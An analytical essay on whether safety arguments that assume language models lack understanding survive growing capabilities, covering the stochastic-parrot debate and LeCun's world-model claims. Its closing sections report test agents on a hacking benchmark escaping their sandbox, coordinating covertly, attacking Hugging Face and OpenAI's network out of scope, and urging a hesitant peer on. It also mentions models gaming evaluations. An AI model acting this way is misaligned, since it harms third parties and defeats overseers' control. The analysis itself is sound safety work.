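# Whether safety arguments that depend on AI models lacking understanding survive as capabilities grow

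## What it means for a model to lack understanding, and how a safety argument can rest on it

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of a text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Critics call these models "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021, to say that the models string words together without reference to meaning.

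Linguists and philosophers still dispute that description, but people draw practical conclusions from it. Some conclude that a system without understanding cannot be very dangerous, and others that nobody should trust it with important decisions. Both groups assume that language models lack understanding, which can mean at least six different things. A given model may well lack some of the six and have others.

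### How developers make a language model

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning an immense body of text, much of it from the internet. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, they give the network a stretch of that text with the last word missing. The network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary (strictly, for every token, which is a word or a piece of one). In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", for which the network should rate "deserved" as likely and "apocalypse" as very unlikely. A separate program compares the output with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to make that word more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights. After an enormous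 number of these adjustments, the developers have a base model.

A base model only continues text. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), asked the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, who was president in 1880. It produced an invented passage about a president who resigned under fire. This is reasonable as text prediction, since history prose follows such a phrase more often than a bare name does. When she also asked for the answer in iambic pentameter, the model treated the request as part of the passage. GPT-2 is also a very weak predictor, as Piper admits, so later training alone does not explain the gap between it and a current chatbot.

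After training the base model, developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it learns to carry out requests. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Sometimes the rewards are based on which of several answers human workers prefer, and sometimes on a check that a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code runs. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can also turn a model into an agent by adding software that gives it memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and lets it work through many steps towards a goal. Piper got her copy of GPT-2 by asking one of these agents, Anthropic's Claude, to find a suitable model and install it, which took under five minutes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*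 (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, the gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (everything after the base model) and from extra computation at the time of use.

"It only predicts the next word" therefore describes the first stage well but not the later ones. One of Piper's readers disagreed, arguing that every stage still produces a next-token predictor, that fine-tuning shifts the probabilities, and that almost all the information is already in the base model. The reader is right about the form of the output, since the model produces probabilities over tokens at every stage. But the meaning of those probabilities changes. In a base model, a probability of 0.8 on a word estimates how likely a human text is to continue with that word. After reinforcement learning, the same number is the model's tendency to pick that word because similar choices earned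 reward, and a solution that no person has ever written can score highly.

Even for a base model, "next-token predictor" describes the training target and leaves open what goes on inside. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), compares the target to evolution, which selected human brains for reproduction, though a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. He cites an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that the model encodes its position in the line along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with other quantities by rotating that curve. Nobody could have inferred this from the training target. Alexander's argument shows that we can't conclude a model lacks understanding just because it was trained to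 predict words. It leaves open whether a given model does understand, and in which sense.

### Six things a model might lack

| The claim | What a model would lack | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No grounding | A connection between words and the things outside language that they refer to | Partly experiment, partly a definition of reference |
| No state representation | An internal encoding of how things are, such as which piece stands on which square | Experiment |
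| No transition model | An internal encoding of what will happen next if someone takes a given action | Experiment |
| No robust reasoning | Inference that holds up when the wording or the setting changes | Experiment, model by model |
| No aims | Outcomes that it steers towards across many situations | Experiment for the behaviour, definition for whether the aims are "genuine" |
| No accountability | The standing to answer for what it asserts or decides | Law and custom |

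The term "world model" can mean a state representation, a transition model or both, and the difference matters a good deal for safety. Suppose a network reads a chess game in notation. If it encodes where every piece now stands, it has a state representation. If it also encodes what the board would look like after a move nobody has made, such as the bishop taking the knight, it has a transition model. Alexander's essay uses the example of a person facing a tiger. The person represents a state by knowing that the tiger is orange and standing by the tree. Working out where it will land when it pounces is a prediction of what comes next, and a full transition model would also cover what the tiger does if the person runs or stays put. Planning depends on this last kind of prediction, because a planner has to compare actions it has not taken. A researcher can look for a state representation with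 a probe, a small classifier that reads facts off a network's internal activity, but finding one does not show whether the network can plan.

Authors also use "world model" in ways that fit neither meaning well. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) treats a world model as a graph of concepts that covers a sizeable part of daily life and whose links people can interpret. By that standard, WordNet, a database of word relations, can be a world model. Such a graph records that a car is a vehicle, but it need not include anything about what happens when someone drives the car into a wall.

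Søgaard writes mainly about grounding. He separates inferential meaning, the relations between pieces of text (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), from referential meaning, the tie between words and the world, and he finds five positions in the literature. John Searle in 1980, and Bender and Alexander Koller in 2020, held that such systems have syntax but neither kind of meaning. Others grant inferential meaning but deny reference. The remaining three camps grant both but disagree about where reference comes from. One camp says it comes from the structure of the model's internal representations. Another says it comes from a chain of use that runs through the training text back to the people who named things. The last says it comes from conversation with people who correct the model, so that only chatbots refer to anything. Søgaard prefers a sixth position, in which internal structure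 and outside connections both contribute.

Søgaard proposes a test for each of these disputes. A model has inferential meaning if it has formed a world model, in his sense. It also has referential meaning if that internal structure lines up with an independent representation, such as one built from images or from another language, and the match helps explain the model's success. His evidence includes programs that extract bilingual dictionaries from the geometry of word representations without seeing any translated examples. A sceptic can accept this result and still object that matching one representation to another is not contact with the world. Søgaard partly agrees, and claims only "weak" reference on this basis.

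Søgaard acknowledges that his test for the dispute about chatbots is circular, because on the chatbots-only view, the outside connections that would give a model reference are the same ones that make it a chatbot. He imagines a base model so good at dialogue that fine-tuning leaves every weight unchanged. The fine-tuned copy and the original are identical, yet on the chatbots-only view only the fine-tuned copy understands language. He thinks this is absurd. Whether or not he is right, two identical models in the same surroundings will do the same things, so this kind of difference cannot make one safer than the other.

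*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, covers more ground and asks which versions of the parrot claim are still alive. Its author counts seven:

| What critics may mean | The essay's verdict |
|---|---|
| Models are Markov chains, tables of which token tends to follow which | Dead |
| Their competence is brittle pattern-matching | Ill or dead |
| They have the wrong kind of inner process for reasoning | Ill or dead |
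| They cannot revise beliefs | Dead |
| They have no real goals | Ill |
| They have no accountable place in social practice | "Caged and unkillable" |
| They lack a non-computational ingredient, such as a soul | Unkillable |

A commenter pointed out that the list omits grounding, and doubted that the 2021 paper ever equated language models with Markov chains. The commenter also distinguished between describing understanding and defining it, a distinction that applies to the whole list. For example, linguists used to hold that understanding a language requires speakers who share a social world. The performance of language models can count against this claim if it is a theory that describes understanding, but no evidence can if it is a definition.

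The verdicts on reasoning are the most open to challenge. The essay cites expert-level work in contest and research mathematics. Melanie Mitchell cites failures, including a study in which Apple researchers added an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems (five of the kiwis were smaller than average) and every model they tested did substantially worse. These findings are compatible because each holds for the models tested. A claim that models lack robust reasoning should therefore specify which models it covers and when they were tested.

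Some claims about what models lack, such as a soul or a recognised place in social practice, are claims that no evidence could confirm or refute. They cannot support a conclusion about what a model will do. If a model could do everything a capable and hostile person does without these things, their absence would protect nobody. Such claims can still support a conclusion about what people ought to let a model decide.

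### Reassuring and cautionary arguments

Some people argue that a model poses little danger because it lacks understanding. Piper writes that the parrot description, if true, would be grounds for dismissing warnings that AI systems might act against human interests. Others use the same premise to argue for limiting trust in the model. On this view, a system that does not understand a patient or a defendant should not decide the case. How people see AI also affects regulation. Melanie Mitchell observes that people who see it as a tool will want rules like those for medical devices, while people who see it as a possible rogue agent will want limits on the computing power used for training.

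If a reassuring argument wrongly assumes that a model lacks understanding, people have taken too few precautions against a system that could hurt them. If a cautionary argument makes the same mistake, people lose the good that the system might have done. Cautionary arguments of this kind also carry a later risk. People who kept a decision away from machines only because machines do not understand may hand it over once the machines plainly do, even though understanding does not guarantee good conduct, as a fraudster who understands his victim shows.

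A false premise leaves an argument's conclusion unsupported, but it doesn't prove the opposite, because the conclusion may still be true for some other reason. One of Piper's readers complained of commentators who treat the end of the parrot view as proof that superintelligence will arrive within ten years.

### Deleting the premise

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, 2002) describes a method for checking what a plan depends on. Planners list the plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan's success depends on them, and vulnerable, meaning events could make them false. For a dinner on a restaurant patio, good weather is one such assumption. In 1987, Dewar and his colleagues found that a proposed American military doctrine rested on the unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons. The assumption was reasonable,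 and it held, but the planners still changed the doctrine to address the need to keep that lead explicitly.

The same check works on safety arguments. The first step is to state which sense of "understanding" the argument uses, because otherwise someone who loses the argument on one sense can switch to another without saying so. The second is to remove the premise that the model lacks understanding and see what support the conclusion still has. If someone argues that a model cannot run a cyberattack because it has no transition model and so cannot plan, removing that premise leaves the conclusion with no support. If they also point out that the model runs on a computer with no network connection, the conclusion keeps part of its support even if the model turns out to plan well.

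If a safety argument depends on a premise, the next question is how soon that premise could fail. A premise that the model has no body may hold for as long as the design does. A premise about what the model cannot do may fail with the next version, or sooner if someone gives the existing model better tools or more time to work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months.

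It also matters whether anyone would notice the assumption failing. Dewar calls a warning sign chosen in advance a signpost, as the morning's forecast is for rain on the patio. For a language model, the obvious signpost is a test result. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. When a failure might go unnoticed, the sensible course is what Dewar calls hedging, which means preparing for the possibility that the assumption will fail or already has.

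### What a small doubt does to the total

Someone may grant all this and reply that the premise is very probably true. Simple arithmetic shows how far that reply goes. Let p be the chance that the premise is false, r1 the risk of serious harm if it is false, and r0 the risk if it is true. Then

Total risk = p × r1 + (1 − p) × r0

As an illustration, suppose a person is 95 per cent sure of the premise, so p = 0.05. The risk is one in a thousand if the premise is true (r0 = 0.001) and one in ten if it is false (r1 = 0.10). The false case contributes 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 and the true case 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095, for a total risk of about 0.006. This is about six times the estimate from the reassuring argument, which leaves out the false case, and about 84 per cent of it comes from that case. With these values of r1 and r0, the two cases would contribute equally only if the person were about 99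 per cent sure of the premise.

The formula can be rearranged as r0 + p × (r1 − r0), which expresses the deletion test numerically. If r1 and r0 are nearly equal, it hardly matters whether the premise is true. If they are far apart, effort spent on refining r0 is mostly wasted. In the example, cutting r0 to a tenth lowers the total by only 14 per cent. Halving r1, perhaps by keeping the model away from equipment it could damage, lowers the total by 42 per cent, even if nobody ever settles whether the model understands.

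*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when an expert calculates a tiny probability of catastrophe, the figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and the chance of a flaw in that argument may be far larger than the calculated probability. Its test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme example, a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is one chance in a million that the reasoning behind such a figure is unsound, the unsound case accounts for most of the total risk unless the risk in that case is itself below 10⁻³⁴.

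An obvious objection is that nobody can measure p or r1 for a language model. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers routinely use imprecise and contested estimates based on expert judgement, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the choices. The same work addresses the worry that this reasoning could be used to forbid almost anything by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome, however unlikely. It answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A reader who finds the illustrative numbers too high can use lower ones, but leaving p out of the calculation amounts to setting it at zero.

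## The view that language models produce text without meaning

The most influential argument that language models produce text without meaning comes from linguistics. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller set out the theory in 2020, and a year later Bender applied it to the ethics of AI with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They think language models already do harm, largely because readers supply the meaning that the text lacks, and most of their proposals follow from that. But they also use the same premise to dismiss warnings about far more capable systems.

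### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), separate form from meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses the expression to convey. They define understanding as recovering i from e.

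A listener works out what a speaker means partly from knowledge of the language and partly from the situation. Someone who hears that a photographer asked for "a Napoleon" has to work out that the photographer wanted a pose with a hand tucked inside a coat. The thing outside language that a speaker refers to need not be physical, since people also talk about bank accounts, file systems and imaginary worlds.

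Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. Such a system receives expressions but not the communicative intents paired with them. They argue that it cannot recover those intents from the expressions alone, however many it receives, and conclude that it cannot learn meaning.

In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is very good at statistics, and after listening for a long time it can predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

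O does well when A makes small talk, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it replies with a phrase B often used when A wrote about similar things, "Cool idea, great job!" A, who does all the interpreting, is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who begs for a way to make a weapon out of some sticks, and O has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the test at this point if A survived the bear. When they gave GPT-2 a similar plea, one of its answers was to punch the bear and run to the store.

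Bender and Koller's bear example tests ingenuity as well as understanding, so they add two narrower cases. In the first, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no data showing what any program does when it runs, and is then asked to execute a program. In the second, a model is trained on English text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing linking the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are unfair, but argue that the unfairness comes from what is missing in the training data.

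Bender and Koller (2020) support their argument with evidence from how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart from a live speaker but not from television or radio. On this account, learning depends on child and adult attending to the same thing and both knowing it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, has objected that people such as Helen Keller formed rich concepts without sight or hearing. In slides for a talk, Bender (2026) rejects the comparison because it likens Deafblind people to something plainly not human. The 2020 argument also contains a more direct answer, which is that a Deafblind child, unlike a text predictor, still has other people to share attention with.

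The weakest step concerns what O could do with unlimited text. Bender and Koller reply that O would need to memorise infinitely many messages and replies, because people always have new things to talk about. O might instead work out how ropes, coconuts and bears behave from enough messages about them, and use that to answer a message it has never seen. On the 2020 definition O would still lack meaning, because it would never have encountered a coconut, but A would still have the weapon.

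### From the octopus to the parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses this theory to explain a kind of harm. When people read, even a stranger's words, they automatically picture a writer who has beliefs, wants to get something across and shares some knowledge with them. They do the same with generated text, although no such writer exists. Bender and colleagues argue that no communicative intent lies behind such text, and that the system producing it models neither the world nor what its reader is thinking. They base this claim on the training, which never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. A few lines later, they use the parrot phrase to name a system that strings word sequences together by probability.

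Some experimental evidence supports this view. BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but it had relied on words that happened to give away the answers. When researchers added examples that made those words useless as clues, its score dropped to chance. This is good evidence about BERT and about how easily a benchmark can mislead, but it can't show what every later model does.

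The paper's account of how people read generated text has held up better. In an October 2024 interview in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalls that she and her co-authors felt on "thin ice" with this part of the paper. In late 2020 most language models worked inside larger systems. In automatic transcription, for instance, they chose the likeliest wording for what a human speaker had said. The paper warned about what would happen if people read generated text directly and took it for the words of someone accountable. A few years later, companies were offering chatbots as sources of information.

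The paper gives several examples of harm. In one, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system rendered his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. In another, researchers found that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, which would let an extremist group fill its message boards with imaginary supporters. Neither example depends on the model being clever, and fluent wording makes both worse because it lacks the clumsiness that might have put a reader on guard.

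### What the authors want done

| Proposal | The reason they give |
|---|---|
| Document training data, and collect only as much as one can document | Nobody can trace or correct the biases in data that nobody has described |
| Make companies answer for what their systems produce | Generated text enters conversations with no one behind it |
| Mark synthetic text and images as synthetic | Readers otherwise take them for a person's work |
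| Treat the imitation of people as an ethical "bright line" | People readily credit a fluent system with a mind |
| Move research effort away from ever larger models | Bigger models raise test scores without bringing understanding closer, and they use a great deal of energy |
| Concentrate regulation on present harms | The "powerful digital minds" are imaginary |

The last of these dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the letter's criticism of an "out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful digital minds. The letter cited the parrot paper in support, and the paper's authors objected. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*,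 they agreed with some of the letter's requests, including watermarks on synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those requests.

Their reply, quoted at length in Coldewey's *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter they say ‘ignores the actual harms’* (2023), lists worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power in fewer hands. They call for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for what their products put out. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell as saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

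### What Bender and Mitchell say now

In May 2026 Bender said that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. She also granted that models trained on both images and text have a very thin kind of understanding. This is a smaller change in her position than it may seem, because in 2020 she and Koller had already exempted from their argument training data that links words to something else. Their examples included photographs, dialogues with a record of whether the speakers succeeded, and datasets that label one sentence as following from another. They also accepted that unit tests in Java code, which specify a program's expected output for a given input, could give a suitably equipped learner "partial grounding".

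Bender has conceded nothing on other points. In the 2024 interview she said that a model's output is true or useful only by chance. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, Bender (2026) calls claims about the "capabilities" of language models unsupported, because people extrapolate them from finite tests without a theory of how the system gets its answers. She suggests instead that the model captures how word forms are distributed and that the people testing it mistake this for reasoning.

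Margaret Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, narrows the phrase in another way, by applying it only to language models and not to the larger systems that developers build on them. She also says that the phrase names a logical error, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent model is intelligent. She is right that fluency doesn't establish intelligence, but other evidence might, such as a model's ability to write code that runs.

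Her distinction matters for safety because an agent is one of those larger systems, and the limits of what the whole system can do can't be inferred from a description of the model alone. Some sympathetic critics have reached the same conclusion. Eryk Salvaggio writes in his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests, that he is "stepping back" from the parrot frame for agent systems, and speaks of "stochastic flocks".

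### Whether the claim is empirical

SE Gyges argues in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the 2021 wording makes a factual claim, since a system either has internal structure that tracks the world or doesn't, and that the facts refute it. Gyges points to research in which networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images developed increasingly similar internal representations as they grew, which would be odd if the text networks were learning only surface patterns.

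Bender's 2026 description of the phrase does not avoid this objection, because descriptions can be true or false, and the claim that a text generator has no model of the world can be checked. Her encyclopedia article calls her own account of what the models do an "alternative hypothesis". Bender and Koller also made predictions in their 2020 paper. They wrote that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive conversation test, and that no pure language model could complete "three plus five equals". The second prediction has since proved wrong.

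Part of the confusion arises because the 2020 argument concerns only grounding, while the 2021 claim is that language models lack both grounding and any model of the world. In the terms used here, a model of the world could be a state representation or a transition model. A network could have either without grounding, just as O might learn how ropes behave without ever touching one. So even a sound argument that language models lack grounding would not show that they lack a model of the world.

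Gyges makes a different complaint, that the 2020 argument is circular. If meaning requires something outside language and the training data is all language, the conclusion is already in the definition. This is slightly unfair, because the argument also needs the substantive claim that nobody can infer what is outside language from language alone. People often infer what they cannot observe from the traces it leaves, as geologists do with ancient seas. Bender and Koller themselves say it would seem to contradict their conclusion if systems trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as systems trained on matched translations. They add that one could instead decide that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who always responds this way has turned the claim into a definition, and can no longer use it to predict what a model will be unable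 to do.

Gyges also questions whether the argument applies to current models. Developers have trained every major model since GPT-4 on images as well as text, and they use reinforcement learning on the results of running code and checking proofs. Bender and Koller exempted this kind of data, so the argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, and extending it to the models people actually use goes beyond its premises. This objection seems right, but it doesn't show that current models fully understand language. Running code can tie the words of a programming language to what programs do, and photographs can tie "dog" to the look of dogs, but neither does much to tie "grief" to the feeling it names.

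### The policies without the premise

Suppose that a language model does understand, in every sense an experiment could reveal: it represents the world, predicts the results of actions and tracks what its reader believes.

The case for documenting training data does not depend on whether models understand language. Gebru has proposed datasheets that describe what a dataset contains and how people should use it. She told The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, that the idea came from her experience as a circuit designer, a field where engineers want a datasheet even for a capacitor. A model that understood every word of its training text would still have learned from a skewed sample. GPT-2's text came from pages that users of the website Reddit had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men. If larger datasets bring understanding,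 developers give up more by following the rule to collect only what they can document. That bears on how strict the rule should be, but developers would still need to document the data they use.

The argument for accountability holds just as well if models understand language. Employers often have to answer for what their employees do at work, even though employees understand it. Margaret Mitchell (2024), in testimony to a United States Senate committee, asked for recourse for people whom AI has harmed and for metadata standards that record where media came from. Someone who thinks that models understand everything could support both. Marking synthetic media also helps readers who want to know whether a person wrote something, however well the machine writes.

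The case for limiting how models imitate people also survives, but for a partly different reason. Bender and colleagues worry that readers see a mind where there is none. If a model did understand its readers, they would be less mistaken about this. But they could still mistake the model for a human, and a model that tracks what people believe is better able to manipulate them. A ban justified only by the worry about imagined minds would look obsolete just as manipulation became a serious risk, so it makes sense to include manipulation in the reasons for the ban.

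Bender and colleagues advised moving research away from larger models, partly because the effort spent on beating language tests might be leading the field "down the garden path", away from real understanding. If scale does bring understanding, that reason no longer holds, but their concern about energy use still applies. Their paper cites an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.

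The proposal to concentrate on present harms combines two claims. The first is that exploitation, biased systems and wrongful arrests deserve action now, which is true regardless of what models understand. In a 2023 statement, the organisers of FAccT, a research conference on fairness and accountability in computing, called for policy on harms from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", which requires no premise about minds. The second claim is that highly capable systems deserve little concern because they are imaginary. The 2023 reply supports this claim only with the word "imaginary" and gives no other reason to think that such systems could not exist or would be safe.

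A defender could instead argue that legislators have limited time, and that time spent on extinction is taken from people whom a faulty system has already harmed. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how legislatures behave, and the pause letter fits it poorly, since the letter asked for audits and legal liability as well as watermarks. A defender could also point to the companies' motive. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender calls their warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". Companies do gain from looking powerful, and that motive to exaggerate is a reason to check their claims, but it can't show that the claims are false.

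The word "unsubstantiated" is more promising because it makes the dismissal a claim about evidence rather than about minds. That also makes the dismissal much easier to overturn. The estimate cited earlier of how fast agents are moving on to longer software tasks, measured by how long the tasks take human professionals, is directly relevant, as is any test by an outside evaluator with no commercial interest in the result.

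Anyone who shares the 2023 reply's concern about companies centralising power also has a reason to care how capable AI systems become. The more of people's work a company's systems can do, the more power the company can gather with them. Gyges notes that the Chinese government uses language models in minority languages to watch ethnic minorities, and that this surveillance is a problem only because the models work.

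## The view that systems without world models cannot cause catastrophe

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees with Bender that people mistake fluent language for intelligence. He thinks language models lack a transition model, the ability to predict what will follow from an action, and he wants to build machines that have one. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist and started AMI Labs, which has raised about $1 billion to build them. He also thinks warnings about human extinction are baseless, and told Fortune that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

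### The argument in steps

LeCun has spread his reasoning over several talks and interviews. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. To threaten humanity, an AI system would have to pursue a goal on its own, through many steps and in unfamiliar circumstances.
2. Doing that takes planning, which means comparing possible actions before taking any of them.
3. Planning takes a transition model.
4. Language models have no reliable transition model, and more text will not give them one.
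5. Language models are therefore a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.
6. They are therefore no threat to humanity.

LeCun defends the middle step of the argument most fully. In an April 2026 talk (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026), he used "world model" to mean a transition model and said that almost none of today's agents have one. He called the industry's bet on reaching human-level intelligence with language models "complete BS".

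His main evidence is that AI handles symbols better than physical objects. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, he said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car drives itself in all conditions, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, also reports his explanation that language comes in fairly predictable sequences and most physical events do not. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports the related claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

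LeCun mostly leaves the opening steps unstated and moves quickly to the last one. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun, speaking in Seoul, called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He also argued, without relying on claims about world models, that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take charge.

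### The exception for mathematics and software

At the same event, LeCun said that current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He had made a similar concession at a Paris technology fair, where he called language models superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

The exception makes sense on his own theory. Code is a sequence of symbols, and a computer usually reports the result of a command at once. An agent that predicts badly can try something, read the error message and try again, which a robot cannot do with a dropped glass. But the exception weakens the argument considerably, because hospitals, banks and power grids run on software, and attacking them through a network does not require handling physical objects. Anyone who claims that language models lack a transition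 model therefore has to specify which environment they mean. The claim may be true of kitchens but false of computer networks, which are what matter for a cyberattack.

Evidence can overturn the claim that AI systems lack world models. Researchers have found state representations inside some networks, and a theorem shows that an agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals must have learned a transition model.

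The last step has a separate problem, because a system can fall far short of human intelligence and still do enormous damage. NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017, had no intelligence at all, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. LeCun could fairly reply that this was nowhere near extinction, but a system's overall distance from human-level intelligence doesn't show how much harm it could do if it were better than people at software and worse at nearly everything else.

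The claim that AI systems are "not smart enough" is also only about current systems. At Brown, LeCun said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. That forecast may be right, but it makes the reassurance temporary, and LeCun's own work is meant to shorten the time it lasts.

### The same premise as a warning

In the Brown lecture LeCun also said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". He had told a group of British parliamentarians much the same in January 2026. CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) quotes him calling this approach "a very bad way of designing systems". In Seoul he asked how anyone could make sure that a system that can't predict the consequences of its actions would act safely.

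LeCun is reassured about extinction and wary of agents because of the same premise. These positions are consistent if the dangers differ in size. He probably means that an agent that can't foresee consequences might wipe a company's database but couldn't outmanoeuvre humanity. That view requires the accidents to stay small, however, and their size depends less on what an agent can predict than on what its owners have connected it to and how many copies they run.

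### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what they could do. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

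Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for each other, and then a way onto the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that one agent had given the others hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, running commands on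 its servers and obtaining some private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, after agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research network. The company connected the two intrusions the next day.

By then the agents had little use for answers, because they had found a shortcut to the flags within hours of setting up the message board. They kept going because they had read a public description of ExploitGym and believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

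This is evidence against the claim that such systems cannot plan. The agents compared several approaches, divided the work and ran experiments to learn what an action would do. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could see the result. The agents were wrong about the scorer, and LeCun could argue that a system with a better transition model would have submitted its flag and stopped. But the error did not make them harmless, because it was the reason they attacked another company.

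The investigators' numbers are approximate. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public material from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### Whether the agents did what OpenAI asked

LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). He called such incidents "totally preventable". In Seoul, he also blamed leaky sandboxes, and companies that deploy agents without enough security expertise, for recent AI-related attacks on Korean financial firms, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

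The first half of this is partly true. OpenAI had asked the agents to beat a hacking test, and nearly everything they did was aimed at passing it. But "exactly" goes too far, because OpenAI describes the behaviour as misaligned with the assigned tasks and says that no human directed it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that its instructions covered the exercise and not an outside company. It paused, and another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

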